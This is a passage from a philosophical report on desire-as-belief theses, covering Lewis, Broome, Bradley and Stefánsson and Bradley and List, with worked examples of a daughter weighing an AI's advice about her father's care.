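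Graham Oddie drew a more drastic conclusion from Price's example. Suppose the narrator works out that his aunt's death is good to degree 3/4 and is certain of this. He then learns that she has died in a recession, and becomes certain that her death is good to degree 0. Conditioning never lowers a credence of 1, so Oddie inferred that beliefs about degrees of goodness don't change by conditioning. He thought that evaluative propositions change their truth values over time, much as "It is raining" does from day to day. Piller replies that the example doesn't count against conditioning, because a degree of goodness is an expectation, and new evidence changes the expectation that the belief is about. Broome's formula allows a simpler answer, which is that the narrator was never certain how good the world would be if she died. He had a credence of 3/4 that it would be good to degree 1 and 1/4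 that it would be good to degree 0, and conditioning can change those credences.

Ana should therefore condition instead on the fact that the AI gave a certain answer, as she did above, or on a value hypothesis, if she comes to accept one outright. If she conditions on the answer, she allows for error by the AI, and her values become 7.1 and 4.7. Conditioning on hypothesis 1 itself would treat the AI as infallible and make them 10 and 4.

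In Ana's example, hypothesis 1 was a fixed proposition, and her credence in it matched her credence that the world is good to degree 10 given that her father stays. Both rose from 0.3 to 0.63. The match held only because the AI's answer had nothing to do with where her father would live. Suppose instead that the AI always picks hypothesis 1 when the user is going to keep her father at home, and otherwise is right 80% of the time. Ana starts with a credence of 1/2 that he will stay. When the AI picks hypothesis 1, her overall credence in that hypothesis rises to about 0.39, but her credence in it is still 0.3 given that he stays, and 0.63 given that he moves. The value of staying remains 4.4, and the value of moving falls from 5.4 to 4.7. If she used 0.39 for both options, she would get 5.1 for staying and 5.2 for moving, both wrong. On Broome's thesis, she should evaluate each option using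 her credences conditional on that option.

A separate difficulty arises when the agent learns A itself. Jeffrey set the zero of desirability so that a proposition already known has no news value. Broome's formula doesn't reset in this way, although Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, regards the mismatch as a mere change of scale.

### Nissan-Rozen's result

The main formal challenge to this approach is Nissan-Rozen's theorem, which implies that Broome's anti-Humean must reject at least one of three further conditions. *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* treats Desire by Necessity and Broome's thesis as the same thesis, so the theorem applies to both.

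Bradley and Stefánsson cite the paper for its discussion of the Principal Moral Principle, on which the desirability of A, given that A is good to degree i, is i. One might suspect that this principle is what makes trouble for Broome. By itself it does not. Ana's example satisfies it: given that hypothesis 1 is true, staying is good to degree 10, and she values it at 10. She also obeys the averaging rule and updates by conditioning, and her case is far from trivial, since she is uncertain about value and has definite preferences. (This is an argument from the example and not a step in Nissan-Rozen's proof.)

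The principle can even hold for every proposition at once, provided that "A is good to degree i" agrees with G_i wherever A is true. That is the many-level form of what Price's equation required, and it has the same odd consequence for arithmetic. Averaging then gives

V(A) = sum over i of i × C(A is good to degree i, given A).

The case would become trivial again if we required that the words "given A" make no difference, so that Ana's opinion about how good A is could never depend on whether A is true. This requirement is Independence with more levels. A defender of Broome has good reason to reject any condition that implies it, because John's arrival at the party and Agatha's death are ordinary counterexamples. Conditioning and the Principal Moral Principle are much harder to give up if Ana hopes to learn values from anyone. Without conditioning, the AI's answer has no agreed effect on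 her credences, and without the principle, or something close to it, a change in her beliefs about the good need not change her desires.

### Smith's objection to desiring the good as such

A person who satisfies Broome's equation, read the anti-Humean way, may seem to care about the wrong thing. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith raised this kind of objection to the view that moral beliefs move people only with the help of a separate desire to do what is right. He argued that good people care directly about their friends, fairness and those who are suffering, and that someone who cared about these things only because they were right would have turned morality into a "fetish".

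Schwarz's Frederic fits the description, and perhaps Ana does too. She rates her father's contented years at home at 10 if contentment matters most and at 2 if it doesn't. Unlike most daughters, she seems to care about the good, and about her father's contentment only if it is good.

Part of the answer is that a desirability function assigns numbers to propositions and doesn't record which desires a person has for the sake of which others. Two women could share every number in Ana's table, one because she loves her father and is trying to work out what loving him well involves, and the other because she wants to have done the correct thing. Smith's criticism applies to the second woman, and we can't tell from the equation which of them Ana is. Her uncertainty also matters, because someone who is torn between her father's happiness and his safety can ask which matters more without being cold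 towards either.

The objection is more serious if the AI tells her that her father's contentment doesn't matter at all, because she might then stop caring. Her prior credences give her some protection. If she began with a credence of 0.001 in that hypothesis, an AI that was right 80% of the time would raise it only to about 0.004. But that protection depends on her confidence that his contentment matters, and one might hope she would still care about him even if she lost that confidence.

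She could have some concerns that the argument doesn't apply to. Suppose that half of the value she gives each option is its expected goodness, and the other half is an attachment to the family home that rates staying at 8 and moving at 4, regardless of what is good. Before she asks the AI, staying comes to 6.2 and moving to 4.7. If the AI picks hypothesis 2, they come to about 5.4 and 4.9. She wants her father at home whichever answer the AI gives, and its statements about value change her valuations only half as much as they would if she valued only expected goodness. On the anti-Humean reading of Broome's standard, she is no longer fully rational.

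A defender of the thesis can reply that goodness may already include such attachments. Perhaps it is good for a daughter to love her father for his own sake, and a world in which she drops him on an AI's advice is worse. The values assigned under both hypotheses would then have to include that loss. This answers the charge of coldness fairly well, but only if Ana's table includes such losses before she hears the advice, since conditioning on the AI's answer will not add them.

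## Bradley and Stefánsson: desirability changes when a proposition is learned

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance, the premise that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged, because they think it conflicts with the decision theory Lewis used.

The conflict comes from how Jeffrey values a tautology, a proposition that is true whatever happens. Let T be the tautology that Ana's father either stays at home or doesn't. Nobody could welcome or regret this as news, so Jeffrey gave T a desirability of 0, whatever the agent believes. By the averaging rule,

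V(T) = V(A) × C(A) + V(not A) × C(not A) = 0.

As Ana grows more confident of A, the second term shrinks to nothing, so V(A) has to approach 0. Suppose that staying is worth 10 more to her than moving (an invented figure), so that V(A) − V(not A) = 10. Then V(A) = 10 × C(not A) and V(not A) = −10 × C(A):

| Credence that he stays | V(A) | V(not A) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −9 |
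| 0.99 | 0.1 | −9.9 |
| 1 | 0 | undefined |

Jeffrey concluded that "one who believes that a proposition is true cannot desire that it be true". Bradley and Stefánsson find the same thought in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that people desire only what they don't yet have. It also fits the idea of news value. Someone who is almost sure of surviving the day won't be excited to hear that she will, though she would be devastated to hear that she won't. And if the strength of a desire is how much a person would give up to make something true, she should give up nothing for what she already knows is true.

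The value of T doesn't have to be 0. Lewis's scale from 0 to 1 generally rules out 0, but any fixed value for T has the same effect. Stefánsson had already argued against Invariance in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014), where he noted that Jeffrey accepts a thesis that implies Invariance.

Schwarz shows how the same theory can seem to imply both Invariance and its opposite. Suppose two worlds are equally likely and have values of +1 and −1, so the tautology T has a value of 0. The agent then learns that the second world is actual. If each world keeps its value, T falls to −1, because the second world is now the only way T can be true. If T keeps its value of 0, the second world must rise from −1 to 0. Schwarz regards the choice between holding the worlds' values fixed and holding T's value fixed as a choice of scale, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

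If that is right, denying Invariance should not be enough to save the simple desire-as-belief thesis, V(A) = C(A°). A short argument, not found in these papers, shows that it isn't enough. Suppose Ana thinks her father might stay (A), and that his staying might or might not be good. If she learns that he stays and this is good, her credence in A° becomes 1, so the thesis requires V(A) = 1. If she learns that he stays and this isn't good, her credence in A° becomes 0, so the thesis requires V(A) = 0. In both cases she is now certain of A, so V(A) equals V(T). But V(T) is the same number in every state of mind, so it can't be 1 in one case and 0 in the other. The simple thesis therefore fails on either scale if A° is fixed.

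### Lewis's argument for Invariance

Lewis had a reason for holding the values of worlds fixed. He observed that Invariance holds for a proposition if it holds for each of the fully specific cases in which the proposition is true. A case that specified only the ordinary facts would not be specific enough, because Ana might change her mind about how good it was. So Lewis included in each case a complete hypothesis about what is good. Ana doesn't have to consult her own opinions about the good to value such a case, because "we just follow the built-in hypothesis," as Lewis wrote.

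Lewis's example is a case in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer terribly forever. He says this case would be good. He thinks pain is no good, so he gives the case negligible credence, but his opinion doesn't affect how good the case would be if it were actual.

Bradley and Stefánsson reply that Lewis's argument requires cases that specify everything, including their own goodness. If a case specifies that staying is good, it must also specify whether it is good that staying is good, and so on. Eventually, a proposition must describe the whole case and include the claim that it would be good if that same proposition were true. They see no reason for an anti-Humean to believe in propositions about their own goodness. Someone can think it would be good if it rained tomorrow without having a view on whether it would be good for rain to be good. Their alternative,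 which Bradley and List developed, treats a possibility as a factual world paired with an evaluative one, and its value propositions are about the facts only.

The reply succeeds against Lewis's argument as he stated it, but his pain example doesn't seem to need self-evaluation. In the earlier example with two value hypotheses, Ana gave her father's staying a value of 10 on the hypothesis that contentment matters most. That number came from a fact and a hypothesis about facts of that kind, and nothing in the example evaluated itself. Her confidence in the hypothesis didn't affect the 10. Lewis therefore seems right that beliefs don't alter comparisons between fully specific cases. But he doesn't establish that the zero of the scale has to stay where it was, and Invariance doesn't follow without that.

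### Desirability on a supposition

Bradley had already proposed a measure of desire that moves the zero. Up to now, "V(A given B)" has stood for V(A and B). Bradley subtracts the value of the supposition itself:

V(A given B) = V(A and B) − V(B).

If B is A, the result is 0, so no proposition is desirable on the supposition that it is true. *Conditional desirability* (1999) presents conditional attitudes as part of someone's current attitudes. She forms them by considering the possibility that the condition is true, and they are not predictions of what she would want after learning it.

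Schwarz recounts an argument for Bradley's formula. Suppose that A and B are independent and each is worth $5 to you, so that having both is worth $10. If you already have B, it is natural to think you should pay $5 for A. Bradley's formula gives $5, while V(A and B) would be $10. Schwarz adds that a different test supports using V(A and B). If desirability is how happy you would be to learn that something was the case, then on the supposition of B you would be as happy about A as about A and B together.

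In *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, Bradley (2022) defends the formula in an exchange with James Joyce, a causal decision theorist. He compares it to conditional probability. The probability of getting wet given rain doesn't depend on how likely rain is. Likewise, the desirability of getting wet given rain should measure only the difference that getting wet makes when it rains, without including how desirable the rain itself is. Joyce prefers an absolute measure, the desirability of the situation in which both propositions are true, though he keeps the ordinary relative measure for probability. Bradley finds that combination odd but agrees that absolute measures can also be of interest.

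Joyce's argument concerns choice. Suppose someone is deciding whether to go birding or surfing and doesn't know whether a friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Joyce thinks this person has to compare how desirable the binoculars would be if she went birding with how desirable the wetsuit would be if she went surfing, and that this requires values on a common scale across the two suppositions. Bradley answers that she can compare the two outings from her current point of view, by averaging the values of the ways each might turn out.

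Suppose birding is worth 10 with binoculars and 6 with a wetsuit, and surfing is worth 8 with a wetsuit and 0 with binoculars. If the friend is equally likely to bring either, birding is worth 8 and surfing 4, so Joyce and Bradley both recommend birding. On Joyce's absolute measure, binoculars given birding are worth 10 and a wetsuit given surfing is worth 8. Bradley's relative measure subtracts the value of the outing, which reverses the order: binoculars are worth 10 − 8 = 2 and the wetsuit 8 − 4 = 4. Bradley's numbers correctly measure how much difference the equipment makes, but someone who used them to choose the outing would go surfing, the less valuable outing.

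Ana could make this mistake with advice. Suppose an AI tells her that a stairlift would be worth 3 if her father stayed, and that a room facing the garden would be worth 5 if he moved. If these are relative values, they don't imply that the care home with the garden room is better than the house with the stairlift. She can use them to choose which improvement to seek once she has decided where he will live.

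### Two friends in the water

Bradley and Stefánsson also reject the simple thesis for a reason that doesn't involve learning. Suppose you are sailing with two friends, who both fall overboard and will drown without help. You care about them equally. Let F be the proposition that the first friend is saved and B the proposition that both are. You are almost certain that it would be good to save the first friend, so your credence in F° is, say, 0.99. But saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one. The simple thesis then implies that your credence in B° should be about 1.98, which is impossible because no credence can exceed 1.

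A defender could say that your credence in F° should be lower, but it would have to be below 1/2. You would then be less confident that saving your drowning friend is good than that a fair coin will land heads. With more friends in the water, your credence would have to be lower still. If six had fallen in, you could be no more confident that saving a given one would be good than that a die will land on six. It doesn't help to start with the desire instead and place saving one friend in the bottom half of the scale, because the thesis then requires a low credence too.

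Another defence is that saving both friends is only slightly better than saving one. If you were 90% sure that saving one would be good and 95% sure that saving both would be, the thesis would make saving both about 5% more desirable than saving one. Yet someone who had already pulled one friend out would still risk a great deal for the other. Saving the second friend might add less value in some cases, such as when the two hate each other, but rationality doesn't require this to be true of everyone's friends.

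The last defence they consider is that "twice as desirable" is meaningless because the zero of a desirability scale is arbitrary. They answer that the simple thesis fixes the scale, with 0 for what is certainly bad and 1 for what is certainly good. If saving neither is certainly bad, then saving both is twice as desirable as saving one when you are indifferent between saving one for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither.

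The factor of two also depends on how likely the friends are to be rescued anyway, as a calculation added here shows. If each friend had an independent 1/2 chance of being rescued without help, the news that the first was safe would be worth 1.5 rescues, because the second would still have a 1/2 chance. The news that both were safe would be worth 2. Under the thesis, the credence in F° could then be as high as 0.75, which is less absurd than a limit of 0.5 but still far too low. When rescue is unlikely without help, as Bradley and Stefánsson assume, the factor is close to two.

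The example counts against every thesis on which things are simply good or not good, including versions formulated in causal decision theory. It also shows why Ana should ask which option is better. She may be almost certain that staying and moving would both be good for her father. An AI that could only answer "good" or "not good" would then call both options good, which wouldn't help her choose between them even if one was much better.

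### Goodness levels that move with the zero point

Under Broome's desire-as-expectation thesis, V(A) equals an average of goodness levels weighted by C(G_i given A). There are many levels, so saving both friends can be much more desirable than saving one. The thesis follows from Jeffrey's averaging rule, provided that every world in level G_i has value i. But Bradley and Stefánsson notice that it seems to fail when the agent learns A. V(A) then falls to the value of the tautology, while the weighted average stays the same because conditioning on A doesn't change credences that are already conditional on A.

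Their solution is to let the content of the levels depend on the agent's desirability function. G_i(V) is the set of worlds to which V currently assigns the value i, and the revised thesis, which they call Desire-as-Expectation*, is

V(A) = sum over i of i × C(G_i(V) given A).

In the simplest version of the example, the worlds in which Ana's father stays belong to level 5 when her credence that he will stay is 1/2. When she learns that he is staying, V assigns those worlds 0, so they move to level 0, and both sides of the equation are now 0. The sentence "the world is good to degree 0" keeps its meaning in one sense, but it is now true in a different set of worlds.

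This lends some support to Hájek and Pettit's suggestion that "good" is indexical, but here, unlike in their suggestion, a rule determines how its content changes. When Ana learns E, every world that remains possible loses the same amount, V(E), which is how good the news of E was. A world at level i therefore moves to level i − V(E).

Bradley and Stefánsson's illustration obscures this a little. Someone thinks it would be very bad if the Liberal Democrats won an election, hears the party's leader explain its policies, and decides that a win would not be so bad. Bradley and Stefánsson say that the proposition that the party wins has moved to a better place among the goodness levels. But the person may only have become more confident that a win would lead to one of the better possible results. That is an ordinary shift of credence, and it doesn't require any world to change its level, except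 through the general movement of the zero.

### Generalized desire-as-belief

The revised thesis concerns how good the world is. A thesis closer to Lewis's would concern how good *A* is. Let A°_i be the proposition that A is good to degree i. Generalized desire-as-belief says that

V(A) = sum over i of i × C(A°_i).

Bradley and Stefánsson argue that this is consistent with their revised thesis. The two agree if one's credence that A is good to degree i (A°_i) always equals one's credence that the world is good to degree i (G_i) given A. Broome warned against equating these credences because of Lewis's result about conditionals. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the result depends on the assumption that contents are fixed, and that the contents of A°_i, like those of G_i, have to change when the zero moves.

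That blocks the proof, but movement of the zero can't account for all the changes that the generalized thesis needs. In the following example, which is this report's own, the zero stays fixed. Ana has credence 1/2 that her father has run out of savings, which would make any outcome 4 points worse. Care costs money, so her credence that he will stay at home is 3/4 if his savings are gone and 1/4 if they aren't.

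| | Savings gone | Savings intact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Father stays at home | 2 | 6 |
| Father moves to a care home | −6 | −2 |

The news that his savings are gone has a value of 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × (−6) = 0. The news that they are intact has a value of 1/4 × 6 + 3/4 × (−2) = 0. Because both values are 0, learning either piece of news leaves the zero point unchanged, and every remaining world keeps its desirability level. Her desirability for his staying will be 2 if she learns that the savings are gone and 6 if she learns that they are intact.

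If the propositions A°_i keep their contents too, her present expectation of A's goodness must equal the average of what it will be after she learns about the savings, weighted by her present credences. This average is 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 6 = 4. But V(A) is 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 6 = 3, because his staying would be a sign that his savings are gone. So the generalized thesis fails unless "staying is good to degree i" changes its content when she learns about the savings, even though the zero has not moved. Mary's lottery created the same gap between what she wanted and the average of what she would later want.

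Bradley and Stefánsson have therefore shown that the generalized thesis can be consistent, but their explanation of why contents change covers only part of what the thesis requires. Ana can correct for the change in propositions about the world's level of goodness by subtracting one number, but for "staying is good to degree 5" she would need a further rule that re-zeroing doesn't supply. She does better to treat an AI's statement as a claim about how good the world would be, or about a value hypothesis, and work out the value of staying herself.

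### The ranking survives

Take the example in which Ana wondered whether contentment or safety matters most and an AI told her that contentment does. In that example, the value of each possibility stayed fixed. Suppose also that she has a credence of 1/2 that her father will stay, which the AI's answer doesn't affect. Before the answer, the tautology is worth 4.9 on the fixed scale, the average of 4.4 for staying and 5.4 for moving. Afterwards it is worth about 5.9. Subtracting these numbers gives Jeffrey's scale. (The calculation is an illustration.)

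| | Fixed scale | Jeffrey's scale, before | Jeffrey's scale, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He stays, contentment matters most | 10 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| He stays, safety matters most | 2 | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| He moves, contentment matters most | 4 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| He moves, safety matters most | 6 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Staying, on average | | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| Moving, on average | | 0.5 | −1.2 |

The AI's answer was good news worth 1 point because it made Ana expect a better outcome overall. The desirability of each of the four possibilities has dropped by 1 point, but their order and the distances between them haven't changed. So denying Invariance is compatible with the invariance of conditional preference, which *The kinematics of belief and desire* relies on. Ana now prefers that her father stay, as she did on the fixed scale.

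Bradley and Stefánsson use the fixed ordering to reassure those who believe in objective value. They argue that desirability numbers change with belief, but the ranking of worlds as better or worse need not, and only the ranking could be objective. They compare desirability with length and temperature, whose numbers represent comparisons such as "longer than" and "warmer than". On this view, a rational person's desirabilities represent the objective ranking on a scale whose zero point she resets as her beliefs change.

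This reassurance is awkward for Ana if worlds contain only ordinary facts, because her desirabilities would then have to rank those worlds in their true order of goodness. She would already know, for any two complete descriptions of her father's remaining years, which was better. An AI could tell her which description was likely to be accurate, but it would have no value to teach her. Under the revised thesis, the desirabilities of worlds change with learning, but a uniform shift in them doesn't change her basic values.

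Her basic values can change only if the possibilities also specify what is good, as they do in the table. Broome's thesis already allowed for that, and neither the denial of Invariance nor the shifting levels adds to it.

### Copying the AI's number

The shifting zero matters more when an AI reports how good something is. Suppose Ana and the AI agree completely about value, and for both, her father's staying is worth 10 more than his moving. Ana's credence that he will stay is 1/2, and the AI's is 0.99, perhaps because he has told it that he will never leave the house. On Jeffrey's scale, Ana's V(A) is 5 and the AI's is 0.1.

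If the AI reports 0.1 and Ana adopts that number, she will hardly care whether he stays. With a credence of 1/2 in each outcome, she would have to value his moving at −0.1, which makes staying better by only 0.2. If keeping him at home required a stairlift whose cost she counted as a loss of 1, she would refuse to pay. Yet the stairlift is worth its cost by the AI's values and by the values Ana held before she asked.

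So reported levels don't meet the requirement of shared content, because "Staying is good to degree 0.1" picks out one set of worlds relative to the AI's desirabilities and another relative to Ana's. Reported differences do meet the requirement, because the choice of zero cancels out. V(A) − V(not A) is 5 − (−5) = 10 for Ana and 0.1 − (−9.9) = 10 for the AI. The statement that staying is better than not staying also meets it.

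Ana could recover the difference from the AI's level if she also knew its credence, by dividing V(A) by C(not A), which gives 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. But a small error in the credence can change the result a lot. If the AI's credence is really 0.98, it will report 0.2, and if Ana still divides by 0.01 she will conclude that staying is better by 20. An AI's desirability for an act also conveys less the more confident the AI is that its user will do it. An AI that is certain he will stay reports a level of 0 whatever the stakes, and Jeffrey's theory gives it no value for his moving, because moving has a credence of 0.

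Even differences need a shared unit, since an AI that doubled all its numbers would have the same preferences but report a difference of 20 instead of 10. A *ratio* of differences is the same on every scale. If the AI tells Ana that staying is better than moving by five times as much as having the stairlift is better than not having it, she can use this whatever scale each of them uses. She and the AI must also agree on what each option would lead to, or the difference will reflect the AI's forecasts as well as its values.

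The revised thesis does not by itself meet the uptake requirement. Because G_i(V) is defined as the worlds that V places at level i, the equation holds for anyone who obeys Jeffrey's averaging rule, including someone indifferent to the good. If Ana is to want something more because the AI has convinced her that it is better, she needs a further norm that makes her desirabilities follow the true ranking. Bradley and Stefánsson allow an anti-Humean to add such a norm by saying that a change in the agent's beliefs about value grounds the change in her desires. With that norm added and value hypotheses among the possibilities, the thesis meets the requirement.

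It does well on stability for the same reason. The equation holds after every update because the levels move with V. As for evidence, the thesis determines only which of an AI's statements Ana could use if they were reliable, not whether they are reliable.

### Letting the value of the tautology vary

Bradley and Stefánsson mention another reply to Lewis, which keeps Jeffrey's averaging rule but reinterprets desirability so that the tautology's value can change. In 1977, Jeffrey considered no longer fixing that value at zero. Schwarz recommends holding the values of worlds fixed in general, to avoid switching between scales.

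The reinterpretation is easy to understand if V(A) is how good Ana expects the world to be if A is true. V(T) is then how good she expects the world to be overall. In her example, this rose from 4.9 to 5.9 because the AI's answer made her more hopeful. Campbell, who accepts Invariance, derives something similar for two levels of goodness. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that H would be good and trivially false that its negation would be, so the simple thesis gives V(H) = 1 and V(not H) = 0. Averaging gives V(T) = C(H), so the value of the tautology is the credence that things are good and should change whenever that credence does.

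On this scale Invariance is true, so Lewis's proof against the simple thesis applies again. But Broome's thesis no longer needs levels that change. A world good to degree 10 stays good to degree 10 whatever Ana learns, and V(A) is the same before and after she learns A. Bradley and Stefánsson's version and this one make the same predictions about what she will choose, and adding or subtracting V(T) converts one into the other. Their objection to Invariance is sound for news value, but whether the expectation thesis holds does not depend on it.

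The scale that holds the values of worlds fixed is better for taking advice. If Ana and the AI both use a scale on which staying is worth 10 and moving 0, the AI will report 10 for staying whether its credence that he stays is 0.5 or 0.99, and Ana can adopt that number unchanged. They first have to agree on two reference points. These can't be the options in dispute, because an AI that thought moving was better would rank them in the opposite order. A healthy year and a year of severe pain might work. Even then, they would have to assume that the difference between those two years matters equally to both of them, which doesn't follow from their agreeing on which year is better.

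## Bradley and List: keeping value facts independent of other facts

Lewis's proofs require Ana to learn something that mixes fact with value, such as "A or A°". Bradley and List describe an agent who learns only ordinary facts and in whose credences facts and values are independent. Such an agent can satisfy both the desire-as-belief thesis and Invariance, however much she learns.

Bradley and List begin by noting, as Lewis did, that Independence and Invariance imply each other given the thesis. If C(A° given A) = C(A°), the thesis makes V(A) the same before and after Ana learns A. So a defender of the thesis needs credences on which A and A° are independent now and will stay independent, but she doesn't need a separate argument for Invariance.

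### Worlds as pairs

Bradley and List treat each possible world as a pair. A factual state f settles all the physical facts, and an evaluative state e settles what is good or what ought to be. Any factual state can go with any evaluative state, and the credence in each pair is a product:

C(f and e) = C(f) × C(e).

Take the two futures from the earlier example, w₁, in which Ana's father stays at home for three contented years, and w₂, in which he moves and lives for five duller ones. Suppose she has a credence of 0.3 in w₁ and 0.7 in w₂, and thinks three evaluative states are possible. (The numbers are an illustration.)

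| | Only the contented life is good (0.5) | Only the longer life is good (0.3) | Both lives are good (0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w₁ (0.3) | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| w₂ (0.7) | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The proposition w₁°, that w₁ would be good, is true in the left and right columns, so C(w₁°) is 0.7. According to the thesis, V(w₁) is therefore also 0.7. If Ana learns w₁, the bottom row disappears, and her new credence in w₁° is (0.15 + 0.06) / 0.3, which is still 0.7. If her father's refusal to pack only raises her credence in w₁ to 0.9, the entries in the top row triple and those in the bottom row fall to a seventh of their previous values, but C(w₁°) doesn't change.

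The same holds for any purely factual proposition F, which leaves every evaluative state open, and any purely evaluative proposition E, which leaves every factual state open. By the product rule, C(E given F) = C(F) × C(E) / C(F) = C(E). So if A° is purely evaluative, learning ordinary facts cannot change the agent's credence in it, and the equation holds after every such update.

Lewis wrote that the thesis "collapses into contradiction" except in trivial cases. Ana's case isn't trivial, since she is unsure about both the facts and the values and doesn't value all outcomes alike. But some updates would make her credences stop satisfying the thesis. Russell and Hawthorne show that the thesis requires A° to be independent of "A or B" for every proposition B. If B is purely factual, "A or B" is too, and the product rule guarantees the independence. But when they let B be A° itself, they derive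 what they call the Pessimistic Conclusion, that whatever is not good must be the case.

To avoid this, Bradley and List have to say that Ana never learns "A or A°". This restriction has some justification, because if all her evidence consists of physical facts, it can only remove or reweight whole rows of the table, whereas "A or A°" removes part of a row. In the discussion of Lewis's proof, Ana learned "A or A°" from an AI's approval, but only because she thought its approval depended partly on what was good. With product credences, she can't think that about any physical event.

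### If the facts determine the values

On many theories of ethics, value facts supervene on ordinary facts, so two worlds can't differ in what is good without differing in some other respect. If so, each row of the table contains at most one genuine possibility. Bradley and List reply that Ana doesn't know the correct theory of value, so for all she knows, any of the three columns might be right about w₁. They say it makes sense for a theory of rational agency to use the worlds that are possible for all the agent knows.

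That is a good reply for a person like Ana, but an ideal agent may not have the same uncertainty. If careful thought alone could establish the true theory of value, an agent who had done all the thinking would have only one column left. She would satisfy the product rule but have nothing to learn about value.

The construction also needs Ana to treat facts and values as *independent*, but the reply only gives her a reason to leave every combination of them open. She may think her father is a good judge of his own life, and so more likely to insist on staying if staying would be good for him. A would then be evidence for A°. *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* (2020) examines cases in which people's beliefs about ordinary facts depend on their beliefs about what is right or good, and argues that these cases pose problems for existing views on whether uncertainty about value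 should affect what a person ought to do. Bradley and List only need the product rule to be coherent, since a single non-trivial case refutes Lewis's claim, but Ana needs credences that fit her circumstances.

### Propositions that can come true in several ways

Unlike w₁, the proposition "He stays at home" (A) doesn't specify every factual detail. For such propositions, the equation fails even if Ana's credences obey the product rule. Suppose he could stay at home in just two ways, which are equally likely. In s₁ a neighbour keeps visiting him every day, and in s₂ she moves away and he sees almost nobody. Ana has a credence of 0.9 that s₁ would be good and 0.1 that s₂ would be. The averaging rule then gives V(A) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

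Now Ana half-hears a remark that suggests the neighbour is staying, and s₁ becomes four times as likely as s₂. V(A) rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If she became certain of s₁, it would rise to 0.9. But the remark is only about the neighbour, so under the product rule it can't change her credence in any purely evaluative proposition. Even if one had a credence of 0.5 at the start, it still has that credence when V(A) is 0.74. So no fixed evaluative proposition can serve as A°.

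A mixed proposition doesn't solve the problem either. The obvious candidate is "s₁ is the case and would be good, or s₂ is the case and would be good". Its credence *given A* is always V(A), as Price's equation requires, but its unconditional credence also depends on how likely he is to stay.

Bradley and List's construction doesn't run into this problem because they define the desire for each purely factual proposition as the credence in its value proposition, without checking the result against the averaging rule. But they say in a footnote that the least objectionable version of the thesis covers only maximally specific factual propositions, and that the desire for other propositions may differ from the credence that they are desirable. The neighbour example shows why they need that restriction. Bradley and Stefánsson restate the construction using Jeffrey's desirability function and require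 V(A) = C(A°) for every factual proposition, which is too strong.

As Schwarz notes, probabilities don't affect the desirability of a proposition that can come true in only one way. In Bradley and List's worlds, s₁ can still come true in several ways, one for each evaluative state, so its desirability depends on Ana's beliefs about value but not on her beliefs about the neighbour.

The restricted thesis still determines what Ana should want in general. She sets V(s) = C(s°) for each fully specific factual state and lets the averaging rule do the rest:

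V(A) = sum over s of C(s given A) × C(s°).

Under the product rule, C(s°) equals C(s° given s), so the sum is her credence that whatever happens will be good, given A. This is Desire by Necessity, the thesis that Price's equation led to. (The derivation is not Bradley and List's.) Their restricted thesis and Price's equation therefore assign the same desires as long as facts and values stay independent.

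### Why an AI could teach Ana nothing

When an AI tells Ana that it would be better for her father to stay, the appearance of those words on a screen is a physical event, and Bradley and List's factual states specify all the physical facts. So under the product rule, the AI's statement doesn't change her credence in any purely evaluative proposition, even if the AI is infallible about value.

In the first version of her story, Ana thought the AI would say that staying was good with probability 0.8 if it was good and 0.4 if it was not. The product rule requires these two probabilities to be equal, so she must regard every adviser, even a priest or her mother, as equally likely to praise a plan whether or not it is good. A pang of guilt is presumably something that happens in her brain, so she could not treat that as a sign that she had done wrong either.

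Ana has learned only that the AI said A°, and given her credences, its saying so is no evidence that A° is true. If she conditioned on A° itself instead of on the utterance, she would be accepting it without evidence. Doing so would raise C(A°) to 1 and preserve the product rule, because conditioning on a purely evaluative proposition removes whole columns of the table and leaves the balance between the rows unchanged.

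The assumption that nothing Ana observes has any bearing on value keeps "A or A°", which mixes fact with value, out of her evidence. It also means that she cannot learn about value from testimony.

### Letting reports depend on value

But Lewis's proof concerns only the relation between A and A°. Ana could keep the two independent and still let the AI's reports depend on what is good. The rest of this part explains when this works.

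Let R be the proposition that the AI gives a certain report. Suppose A and A° are independent before the report, and each of the four combinations of A and A° has some credence. Then they are independent afterwards exactly when the probability of the report splits into two factors, one that depends only on whether A is true and one that depends only on whether A° is true:

C(R given a and h) = k(a) × m(h),

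where a is either A or its negation and h is either A° or its negation.

The proof uses the fact that conditioning multiplies the credence in each combination by the probability of the report given that combination, then rescales. If the credences start as products C(a) × C(h) and the probability of the report is k(a) × m(h), the result is proportional to C(a)k(a) × C(h)m(h), which is again a product. Conversely, if the old and new credences are both products, dividing the new by the old and undoing the rescaling gives a probability for the report that is also a product of a factor for a and a factor for h.

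Comparing two AIs shows the difference. Ana starts with a credence of 1/4 in each combination. The first AI judges a plan only on its merits. It endorses her father's staying with probability 0.8 if staying is good and 0.2 if it is not. The second AI does the same for plans that are not under way, but always endorses a plan that is under way.

| | AI that judges only merit | AI that also endorses what is under way |
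| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of endorsement if he stays and it is good | 0.8 | 1 |
| If he stays and it is not good | 0.2 | 1 |
| If he moves and staying would be good | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| If he moves and staying would not be good | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C(A°) after endorsement | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C(A° given A) after endorsement | 0.8 | 0.5 |

For the AI that judges only merit, k is constant, so the condition holds and Ana's desire can rise from 0.5 to 0.8 without conflict. The condition fails for the other AI. If he moves, an endorsement is four times as likely when staying is good as when it isn't, but if he stays, it is equally likely either way. C(A°) rises to 1.8/3 = 0.6 because of the cases in which he moves, while C(A° given A) remains 1/2.

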